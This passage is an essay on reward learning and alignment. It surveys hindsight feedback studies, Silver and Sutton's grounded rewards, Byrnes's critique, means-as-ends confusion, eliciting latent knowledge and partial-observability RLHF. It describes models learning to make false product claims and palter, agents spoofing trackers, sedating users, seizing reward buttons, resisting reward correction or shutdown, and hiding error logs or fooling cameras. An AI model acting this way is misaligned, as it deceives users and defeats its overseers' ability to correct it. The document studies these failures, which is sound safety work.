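hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model P(s)

Her state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what she buys. In the foresight value, it also determines what she expects to find in the box. A reply can therefore raise the foresight value by leading her to a better purchase or by making her more optimistic about a bad one.

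Suppose that none of the three sets has 8K. An honest adviser tells the customer so, and she goes home without buying one, for a utility of 0. A dishonest adviser recommends the cheapest set and says it has 8K, and she is 95% sure that this is true. The foresight value of the dishonest reply is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, and its hindsight value is −1. If one unit of value equals one unit of reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, customers prefer the dishonest shop to the honest one 71% of the time before the purchase and 27% of the time after it.

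Some replies happen to promise a feature the product lacks. Those replies win more comparisons, so the algorithm reinforces them, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

InstructGPT's labellers could check a summary against its source, and the training led the model to make up less in its summaries. Whether reply-level feedback makes a model more or less truthful seems to depend heavily on what the rater can check. The shopping example is close to a worst case because the customer can't check anything that matters until she has bought the product.

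In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how immediate feedback had changed these models. They made three versions of each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the required feature in the first version and lacked it in the second, and in the third the adviser had no information about the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B described the feature as present.

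| Adviser's information about the feature | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions are equally common, so a customer who believed every positive claim would have been right 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. An adviser that always gave a positive answer would be right 33% of the time.

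The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions about the features and measuring the probability it assigned to each answer. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did. They interpreted this as the model becoming uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. This is a small-scale example of the gap between understanding and acting that Yudkowsky's defenders had described. An ordinary reward for pleasing customers produced it, without any goal beyond the shop.

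The harm to the buyer also depends on how a reply misleads. Before training, unsupported claims and paltering (the use of literally true statements to mislead) reduced the buyer's utility by similar amounts, 0.58 and 0.49. After training, paltering reduced it by 0.89, while the effect of unsupported claims barely changed. The phrase "validating the list" in the clinic's Plan C misleads in much the same way as paltering. False claims about features are easier to count than these categories, which call for a little caution because a language model did the labelling, and people who labelled the same kind of text agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

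### What the simulation must not read

Hindsight feedback works only if the result shown to the rater doesn't depend on the reply's claims about it. If the world model is given the whole conversation before it simulates the purchase, it might show the customer unpacking the 8K television that the adviser falsely promised. The rater would then prefer the false reply again, and more strongly than before.

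Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the reply can't change what the chosen product turns out to be. The reply can still affect the result through the customer's choice of product, and it should, because training is meant to improve that effect.

They argue that an inaccurate world model is tolerable for the same reason. Its errors don't depend on the adviser's wording, so the adviser gains nothing by distorting the facts. To test this, they replaced the 70B world model with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training as an adviser. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

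This argument covers errors that a reply could cause, but not errors that already existed. Suppose the simulator tends to assume that a product has any feature its description omits. An adviser could then earn rewards by recommending products with incomplete descriptions, without distorting anything. Hard optimization would find such gaps, just as it finds errors in a reward model. The shop has few of them because the product table usually determines whether the purchase was suitable. It would be harder to simulate what happens to 280 patients after a clinic takes them off its waiting list.

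The rater also has to see enough of the result. In most of the experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought, which the researchers call partial hindsight. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B had them, at $950 and $770, and the information about Option C, at $584, didn't mention racks. The adviser trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had them, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained on partial hindsight told the customer that A was the only suitable choice, although B also had the racks and cost less.

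The customer bought A for $950, when B would have met her needs for $770. Her utility was 770/950, or 0.81, and she had no way of knowing that buying B would have raised it to 1. Her racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. The researchers present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which can still reward an adviser for hiding prices or alternatives. They also tested a version in which the customer learned about everything on offer, and this brought ratings and utility closer together in their charts.

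Then there is the question of how long to wait. A theorem in the paper gives a limit on the error from stopping too early. If the rater sees N steps of the future, the error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, this is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. With a γ of 0.99, it is still about 120 after fifty steps, out of a largest possible difference of 200. So hindsight becomes reliable in the long run, but the long run can be very long if distant results matter.

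A buyer can tell at once whether a television has 8K, but the clinic's results take longer to appear. A rater who saw only the first three months would still prefer deleting patients from the list to treating them, because the deleted patients don't rejoin it until the fourth month. This hindsight feedback would reward the wrong plan even though the rater judged true results honestly.

### From the shop to people's lives

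Training Llama-3-8B only on shop conversations also affected its results on several public tests unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, its average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. In a test where it was prompted for private email addresses, it refused 62% of the time before training, 58% after immediate feedback and 71% after hindsight feedback. On HaluEval, which measures how well a model detects invented information in a given answer, its accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback.

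The effects all go in the expected direction but are modest, and guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval because its questions are yes-or-no. A model that has learned to make false claims about televisions doesn't become generally dishonest, at least at this size and after this much training.

The simulated customers also need scrutiny. In a separate study, 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten. A simulator that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in twenty attempts. The human trial of the advisers is better evidence, but its participants were shopping for an assigned product in a five-minute study that paid $1.10, and a buyer who regretted the purchase could return it.

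The same general mechanism also operates outside the simulated shop. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The two cases differ in that a shopper likes a false claim because of what she expects to happen next, while people may simply enjoy flattery. But both false claims and flattery get good ratings before the user has found out whether the advice was useful.

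That August, OpenAI added in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, and that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are an ambiguous measure of usefulness in hindsight, because people return to a useful adviser but also to one they have become dependent on.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had people rank advice in two ways, by what the person asking would most want now and by what would help in the longer term. The distinction is sensible, and the second question may well produce better ratings than the first. But the raters still had to predict what would help from the advice itself, without seeing the results, so persuasive advice could influence both rankings.

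The real results of advice take time to appear and are hard to interpret. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's. Among the people who received advice, those whose chatbot had personal information about them reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot did not, so the measure could detect some differences.

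Well-being would still be a difficult reward to train on. The shopping experiment needed 11,000 paired comparisons, or 22,000 conversations, which is nearly ten times the number of participants in the British trial. A developer measuring well-being would have to wait weeks for the results and then separate the effect of one chat from everything else that had happened to each person. The researchers in the shopping experiment used simulated customers and generated their dataset in a little over two days.

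*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls on AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, with rewards for results such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. The paper recognizes the problem that reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. If someone feels better after three months and several hundred replies, it is hard to tell which replies helped. Training then tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect, which for a chatbot is the user's immediate reaction.

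Regret has another weakness, which the shopping example doesn't show because the simulated customer had an absolute requirement, so no reply could persuade her that 4K was just as good. Someone who asks whether to leave a job has no such requirement, and months of conversation with a chatbot may change what she counts as a good result. She might then feel no regret partly because the chatbot had changed her standards. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator wouldn't prevent this, because the person giving the rating has still read it.

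## Rewards measured in the world and corrected by the user: Silver and Sutton's proposal

Hindsight feedback still depends on somebody's rating. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both reinforcement learning researchers, want to take most of the reward from measurements of what happened. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which surpassed the best human Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained on human data is running out of good data and can't go far beyond what people already know. Their example of the next stage is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

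Both have since started companies. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *learning from experience* (2026). Sutton cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's investor page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### Prejudged actions and measured results

Silver and Sutton call foresight feedback "prejudgement", as when an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. They say this limits what the assistant can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, and an expert scoring its moves one at a time might well have scored some of them low.

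The shoppers in the previous section made the opposite mistake and overrated bad advice. Both mistakes come from wrong forecasts, and Silver and Sutton propose measuring outcomes instead of forecasting them. They call a reward grounded if it comes from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent working on global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels.

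People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a result, whereas a dietician who scores the recipe is prejudging it. A user also measures a result when she reports how tired she is after exercise or how much her head hurts.

The system that deleted the clinic's waiting list was an agent maximizing a single measurement. Silver and Sutton accept that one fixed signal won't produce an AI that users can steer, so they add a second level of learning. The user states a goal, and a neural network turns measured signals into a reward suited to that goal, which the agent learns from. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network. Hibbard's 2004 plan also had one process that kept learning what to reward while another learned how to act.

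Their own example is a user who asks the assistant to improve her fitness. They don't give a formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

daily reward = a · (steps / 10,000) + b · (hours of sleep / 8) + c · (70 − resting heart rate) / 10

Suppose all three weights start at 1. If the assistant persuades her to walk after work, she takes 9,000 steps, sleeps 7.5 hours and has a resting heart rate of 67, for a reward of 2.14. If it persuades her to run at five in the morning, she takes 14,000 steps, sleeps 5.5 hours and has a resting heart rate of 68, for a reward of 2.29. The assistant learns to recommend the early run. When she complains after two weeks that she is exhausted, the network raises the weight on sleep to 3. The reward is now 4.01 for the walk and 3.66 for the run, so the assistant recommends the walk instead.

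One complaint has corrected the reward for every later day, and the tracker supplies the rest of the data. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say a little human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning. The scheme also did better here than prejudgement, since an expert who had never met her might have approved the early run.

Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to the story of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it used up the planet's resources, much as people revise targets when they see somebody gaming them. They don't promise this will work perfectly. They say long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret.

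### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents good motives, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience. But he thinks the two-level scheme would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

He begins with the lower level, where an agent maximizing some function of heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise forever by threatening to kill her. If "steps" means steps registered by a tracker, the agent could take the tracker off her and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also drug her to make her sleep. An agent whose goal is for its user to pass a Spanish exam in five years could steal money in case it proves useful, or bribe the examiner.

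The two-level scheme is supposed to catch such things by changing the weights. Byrnes imagines 100 signals with 100 adjustable weights, and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every choice of weights rewards something terrible, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help. The fitness example illustrates his point if we add two of his tricks and invent the readings.

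| What the assistant does | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | All weights 1 | Sleep weight 3 | Sleep weight 3, steps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an evening walk | 9,000 | 7.5 | 67 | 2.14 | 4.01 | 3.11 |
| Suggests a run at 5 a.m. | 14,000 | 5.5 | 68 | 2.29 | 3.66 | 2.26 |
| Puts the tracker on a paint shaker | 60,000 | 7 | 70 | **6.88** | **8.63** | 2.63 |
| Sedates the user | 1,000 | 14 | 60 | 2.85 | 6.35 | **6.25** |

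The paint shaker still scores highest after the correction that fixed the early run. If the user notices and the network stops counting steps, sedation scores highest instead. Giving no credit for sleep beyond eight hours doesn't fix this, because sedation also lowers her heart rate and would still score 4.00, compared with 3.11 for the walk.

This is a fair criticism of a weighted sum, but Silver and Sutton proposed a neural network, which would see what passes between the agent and its user as well as what the agent does in its environment. Byrnes says himself that he may have misread their brief description. Such a network could learn to give no reward for sedation, as GPT-4 would if somebody described the case to it. The scheme would then rely on the network to judge outcomes, and the agent could look for cases the network misjudges or hide the sedative from it. Byrnes hasn't proved his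 claim that every available reward is dangerous. He supports it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function he can't find a way to game.

### When the agent can affect the user

The obvious response is to make the user's satisfaction the real reward and treat sleep and steps only as evidence of it. Silver and Sutton mention this reading in a footnote. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes a system that has the overall goal of supporting human well-being and changes course when people show distress. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the subject needs an enormous amount of research.

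Byrnes's answer resembles Yudkowsky's point about a person pressing a button. While the agent can only give advice, it earns good feedback by giving advice the user likes. Once it can act on her directly, it can also earn good feedback by threatening her or by altering her so that she gives good feedback more readily. A reward for fewer distress signals has the same weakness, because the agent could earn it by making people unable to signal distress.

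Like the young smile-maximizer, such an agent might behave well until force offers a higher expected reward. Suppose the user presses a "good" button on 80% of days when the agent does its job. If the agent seizes the button, it gets "good" every day. If it tries and fails, the user switches it off and it gets nothing more. An agent that cares only about the button should stay helpful until its chance of success rises above 80%, then try to seize it.

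Silver and Sutton propose changing the reward, but an agent that plans well under its current weights has a reason to prevent the change. Suppose the sleep weight is 3 and the agent has put the tracker on a paint shaker, which earns it 8.63 a day. If the user gets the network to ignore steps, and the agent cannot sedate her, it will go back to suggesting walks, which earn 4.01 a day under its current weights. It therefore gains 4.62 a day by preventing the correction. An agent that maximizes the user's approval has no such reason to defend the old weights, but it has a reason to take control of her approval.

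Byrnes says developers now train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to work for years and make a lot of money. It stops working when an agent can anticipate being switched off and make plans that survive it, for example by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere. Earlier failures might serve as a warning, but he expects developers to patch those and congratulate themselves.

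He adds a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. A planning agent usually chooses between plans using its own learned estimate of how good they are, and training corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted, so it can be wrong about a new kind of plan. He compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people even take medicine that stops a drug from being rewarding. This is admirable in a person, but an agent that did the same would be editing the reward its programmers chose, and a correction after the edit might come too late.

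How much of this applies to a given system depends on where its behaviour comes from. Byrnes thinks the kindness of current chatbots is some real evidence about them, because they acquire most of their habits by imitating human text. He predicts callousness in agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from experience, so his prediction applies to their proposal, but nobody has built such an agent and tested it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about their scorer are somewhere between current chatbots and the agents Byrnes describes.

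Sutton's public answer to fears of this kind is more general. In a talk Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether the threat is a property of the machines or something people project onto them, given that the machines don't exist yet. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. Byrnes replies that Sutton readily reasons about future machines when he predicts their abilities. He also points out that Europeans could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but often gained more by killing them and taking their land and goods. The prospect of mutual benefit therefore doesn't protect the weaker side when the stronger side can gain more by force.

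### Pressing the button only afterwards

A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought commercial pressure might solve the problem. Agents that learn to please whoever scores them would write papers that look good but don't hold up, and programs that pass their tests but don't work. Companies couldn't sell such work, so they would have to learn to specify rewards properly, and the same methods would help with safety.

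Byrnes thinks companies have an easier option. They can give a person a reward button and tell her not to press it until she is sure she won't regret it. Someone who wants an agent to earn a billion dollars can wait to press it until the money is in the bank and she has checked how it got there. Companies could also add an undo option that reverses the training if she changes her mind. This is hindsight feedback based on real results instead of simulated ones. It requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards, and Byrnes expects such agents to exist before AI reaches human-level generality.

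The reader objected that having people check everything would remove most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that people only have to check the end result. A person can tell that an umbrella keeps her dry without knowing how the factory makes umbrellas.

I find this convincing for umbrellas and bank balances. Byrnes says it fails for research on making AI safe, because people can believe a wrong argument for years, and the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments even if they were wrong. It also offers no protection once the agent can seize the button, however carefully the user presses it. He and the reader agreed that an agent that could take the button but left it alone would be a reason for optimism.

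Byrnes considers limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as fitness over the next hour. He grants that this might remove much of the motive to take control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want agents to gain from experience. He thinks a better reward probably exists, perhaps one modelled on whatever makes most people care about one another, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

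### Means treated as ends

The user's feedback can also mislead the agent when she is honest, the measurements are accurate and the agent never touches the button. People like things both for themselves and for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice can't determine whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream.

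They separate the reward of a state, r(s), from its value, V(s). The reward is what the state is worth in itself. The value also counts everything that should follow if the agent acts as well as possible from then on:

V(s) = expected sum of (r(sₜ) − r\*), starting from s

Here r\* is the best average reward the agent can get per step in the long run, and subtracting it keeps the sum from growing without limit. A mistaken reward function r̂ mixes the two:

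r̂(s) = (1 − β) · r(s) + β · V(s)

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion. (Multiplying r̂ by a positive constant or adding a constant changes nothing, because the agent's preferences stay the same.)

Their example has three states, which I will set in the clinic. Most of the time a patient is waiting for an operation, and the reward is 0 an hour. Each hour there is a 1% chance that a slot opens. The agent can then have the patient prepared, which means an hour of fasting on a trolley and a reward of −1. In the next hour the surgeon operates, the reward is 100, and the agent goes back to waiting with the next patient. But the agent can also leave the patient on the trolley indefinitely.

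An agent that always moves ahead waits 100 hours on average, then spends one hour on preparation and one on the operation. It collects 99 points in 102 hours, or 0.97 an hour, the best possible average. Leaving the patient on the trolley earns the worst average, −1 an hour.

The table sets V at 0 for waiting and compares three rewards the agent might maximize.

| | True reward r | Value V | Mixture with β = 0.03 |
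|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the trolley | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Operation | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Average per hour, if the agent goes ahead with operations | **0.97** | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Average per hour, if it leaves the patient on the trolley | −1 | **97.1** | **1.94** |

The trolley is unpleasant, but its value is 97.1 because an operation should come next. A mixture with 3% value gives the trolley 1.9 points an hour. An operation gives 100 points, but the agent has to wait about 100 hours for the next one, while it can collect the trolley's points every hour. It therefore never operates. With these numbers, anything above 0.99 points an hour for the trolley has this effect, which corresponds to a β of just over 2%.

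Whether an agent with a slightly wrong reward does the right thing can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the patient is already on the trolley and the agent uses the 3% mixture. Over the next ten hours, operating earns more than 100 points and leaving the patient there earns about 19, so an agent that plans only that far ahead would correctly operate. Over the next thousand hours, leaving the patient there earns more, about 1,940 points compared with about 1,100 for operating.

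Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example, for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, the best policy under r̂ is the worst policy under r if the final reward is large enough and the chance of reaching it is small enough. They don't have a theorem for realistic environments, and they say their definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real learned rewards. They expect trouble where good results are rare and where the agent can easily repeat a promising step that is bad in itself.

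Some agents have already learned to collect reward without completing their task. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function based on human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward gave credit for being close to the key. In older work with hand-written rewards, a bicycle-riding agent that got credit for approaching its destination learned to ride in circles.

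Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands. Patients start by resisting the urge for a minute and build up to longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each successful minute, the therapist may do best by repeating the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient leaves and earns it nothing more. Similarly, if someone wants to shut the agent down and each step towards shutdown earns some credit, the agent can collect more by taking such steps indefinitely and never finishing.

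### Why ratings can't simply be added up

Someone asked to rate the patient on the trolley will probably approve, because she expects an operation. Her rating already includes the future. Marklund and colleagues show what this does to the standard method of learning a reward. Suppose people compare two possible next states, s and s′, and choose s with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(V(s) − V(s′)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with values in place of scores. An engineer who fits a reward model to enough of these choices gets r̂ = V plus a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1). The raters judged correctly where each state leads, but the engineer treated their judgements as measures of what the state is worth in itself. In the three-state example, an agent that maximizes the resulting reward will leave the patient on the trolley even if the operation is worth only 1.02 instead of 100.

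Adding up the ratings counts the same operation repeatedly. The state with the patient on the trolley gets 97 points for the operation that should follow, and an hour later it gets another 97 for the same operation, which still hasn't happened. If the agent uses the ratings only to choose the next state, it operates, because 99 is more than 97. If it adds up the ratings of the next two states, leaving the patient on the trolley totals 194 (97 + 97), while operating and returning to the waiting state totals 99 (99 + 0).

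A chatbot that writes one reply and stops receives one rating, so its developers want that rating to include a good forecast. The same rating becomes dangerous when an engineer uses it to reward an agent for every state it passes through, even though the rater has done nothing differently.

One repair is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot looking for treasure in a grid. The usual method scores a short clip of the robot's behaviour by adding up the rewards within it, so it assumes that people are indifferent between two clips in which the robot finds nothing. But people prefer the clip where it moves towards the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add the value of the state in which the clip ends to its score. The agent can learn both functions from people's choices, and then adds up only the rewards. This requires separating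 reward from value almost perfectly, and in the clinic an error of 3% was already too much.

Another repair rewards the agent for changes in value. The agent receives 97.1 for moving the patient to the trolley, 1.9 for going on to the operation and −99.0 for returning to the waiting state. These rewards add up to zero over a full round, and staying on the trolley earns nothing, so they can guide learning without encouraging the agent to keep the patient there. The agent still needs the true reward, because the rewards for changes in value give it no reason to complete a round. Ng and colleagues worked out a general method of this kind in 1999.

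Silver and Sutton's measured signals can be accurate and still have this problem. Steps are mostly a means to fitness, and passing a Spanish exam is mostly a means to speaking Spanish. A tutoring agent rewarded for the sum of exam results might do best by entering its pupil for the beginners' exam every month. The user's reports are safer when they describe something that matters in itself, such as how much her head hurts now. If she reports how satisfied she is with her progress, she is forecasting again, and an agent rewarded for the sum of those reports does well by keeping her always about to succeed.

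Van Roy agrees with Silver and Sutton that the reward should keep changing as the agent learns more about what people want. His example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food as well and corrected the wish before it did any harm, but only if it was uncertain enough about his meaning to ask.

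## The diamond in the vault: judging a plan by what its results would look like

A shopper finds out whether her television has 8K after buying it, and a fitness tracker counts steps after the user takes them. Feedback like this comes too late if a bad plan can't be undone, but a person could judge the plan beforehand by looking at a prediction of its results.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, describe how this could go wrong. Their thought experiment concerns a vault with a diamond in it. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it herself, so an AI system does it for her, as follows:

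1. A predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the footage that the camera would record if the system carried out those actions.
2. A person watches predicted footage and judges how good it looks. Another network learns to imitate her judgements.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high score.

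The owner doesn't have to understand a plan to judge it, so the system can use defences she would never have thought of. But suppose one plan lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, just as it would for a plan that catches the thief, so both plans get the same score.

GPT-4 has the same limitation when it judges two different states from identical descriptions. In the vault, though, the system's own search determines which footage the judge sees, and it keeps plans whose footage looks good.

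A real case of this comes from a 2017 project that trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching, because raters who couldn't judge depth approved of the clips and training made the behaviour more common.

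The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This was easy because they had noticed the problem and knew what a real grasp looked like. The same training method taught another simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, and a clip of a backflip shows nearly everything that matters.

More cameras would similarly help the vault's owner. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool them all. They also think something has gone wrong if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

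### What raters reward when they see only part of the state

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF does in general when raters have a partial view. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world, but the rater sees only some observations and forms a belief about the rest of the state. She compares trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total reward she expects rather than the actual total. RLHF then learns how good each trajectory looks to her.

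Write G for the true total reward of a trajectory and G_obs for the total the rater expects after seeing her observations. Her overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and her underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF produces with the policy that is truly best, and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the trained policy by more, on average, than she overestimates the best policy, and the trained policy looks better to her.
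- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the trained policy by less, on average, than she underestimates the best policy, but its true reward is lower.

In one example, an assistant's task is to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can install it normally, skip the installation, or install it while hiding any error messages.

Suppose the installation works half the time, and a working installation is worth 5. A failure is worth −3 if it appears in the log and −5 if it is hidden, because then nobody knows to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The log shows a message whenever the installation works, and it is empty if the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. When the rater sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

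| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, errors shown | **1** | 1 |
| Installs, errors hidden | 0 | **2** |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the error-hiding assistant by 2 on average, but wouldn't overestimate an honest one. A more suspicious rater would do better, because if she thought more than 60% of empty logs came from hidden failures, hiding errors would look worse to her than showing them.

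Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In another example, the log stays empty when an installation succeeds. If the rater tends to assume from an empty log that the assistant did nothing, the assistant gets more credit for printing a long, detailed log, even though she would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but spends the whole hour explaining. The adviser is better informed, but the student makes less progress. If the rater instead trusts an empty log, an assistant that skips the installation gets credit for having done it.

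Their main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to her. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, and the same problems arise with direct preference optimization. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on the rater's beliefs, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

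Engineers could try to correct for what the rater believes. In four toy settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In practice, engineers would have to learn what each rater believes, and even that might not be enough. In the original software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so engineers can't learn how much the rater would mind that setting by having the rater compare logs. Lang and colleagues suggest checking some cases in full, or letting the rater ask the system what happened.

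### Asking the system what it knows

Christiano and colleagues propose also asking the system. The predictor had to account for the picture in front of the camera to predict what the camera would show, so the missing fact must be somewhere in its internal processing. They call the problem of extracting such facts "eliciting latent knowledge".

Their remedy is a reporter, an additional part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal processing. The owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter answers no, she can reject the plan without knowing how the theft works. The question is about an object in a room, so the reporter doesn't have to describe the system's goals or say whether it is trying to deceive her.

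To train the reporter, people would label cases they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that if the reporter learns to answer honestly in these cases, it will also do so in cases people can't follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's map and converts its position into her terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that. If a picture in front of the camera hides the theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is on the pedestal.

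In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so both reporters give the right answers. The labels don't determine which one training produces, just as the labels on Yudkowsky's eleven pictures didn't determine what counted as a smile. Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfectly accurate translator matches only 9,950.

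Christiano and colleagues look for better data by playing a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other tries to describe a case where it fails. Three of the proposals go like this:

- **Let the person who operated the vault label the case.** Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer might check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that imitates observers would get the case wrong. But a reporter that checks all 100 would get it right and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.
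- **Use AI assistants to teach people more.** People could then label harder cases. Training a network to predict footage might still be a cheaper way to acquire some knowledge than learning to explain it to people. The predictor could therefore know about attacks that people and their assistants don't understand.
- **Give people the best model of the world that a computer can find.** This model might have nothing in it that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could then predict the footage very well without knowing how to answer the question about the diamond.

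In the game, one coherent case of failure is enough to reject a method, however unlikely that case is. The game therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator instead of an honest reporter, but not that this is likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way to answer. They still want a method that works in the worst case, because they fear that one that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards with little warning.

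### When the search gets larger

A judge's mistakes matter more when a system searches through more plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 looks excellent to the judge but is harmful. A set of 100 plans contains 0.01 such plans on average, and a set of a million contains 100.

A larger search also finds more good plans, so these numbers don't determine which plan the system will choose. If one plan in 1,000 both looks excellent and is good, a large search will find about ten good plans for every harmful one. A system that picks at random among the excellent-looking plans would then choose a harmful one about 9% of the time, whether it considered a million candidates or a billion.

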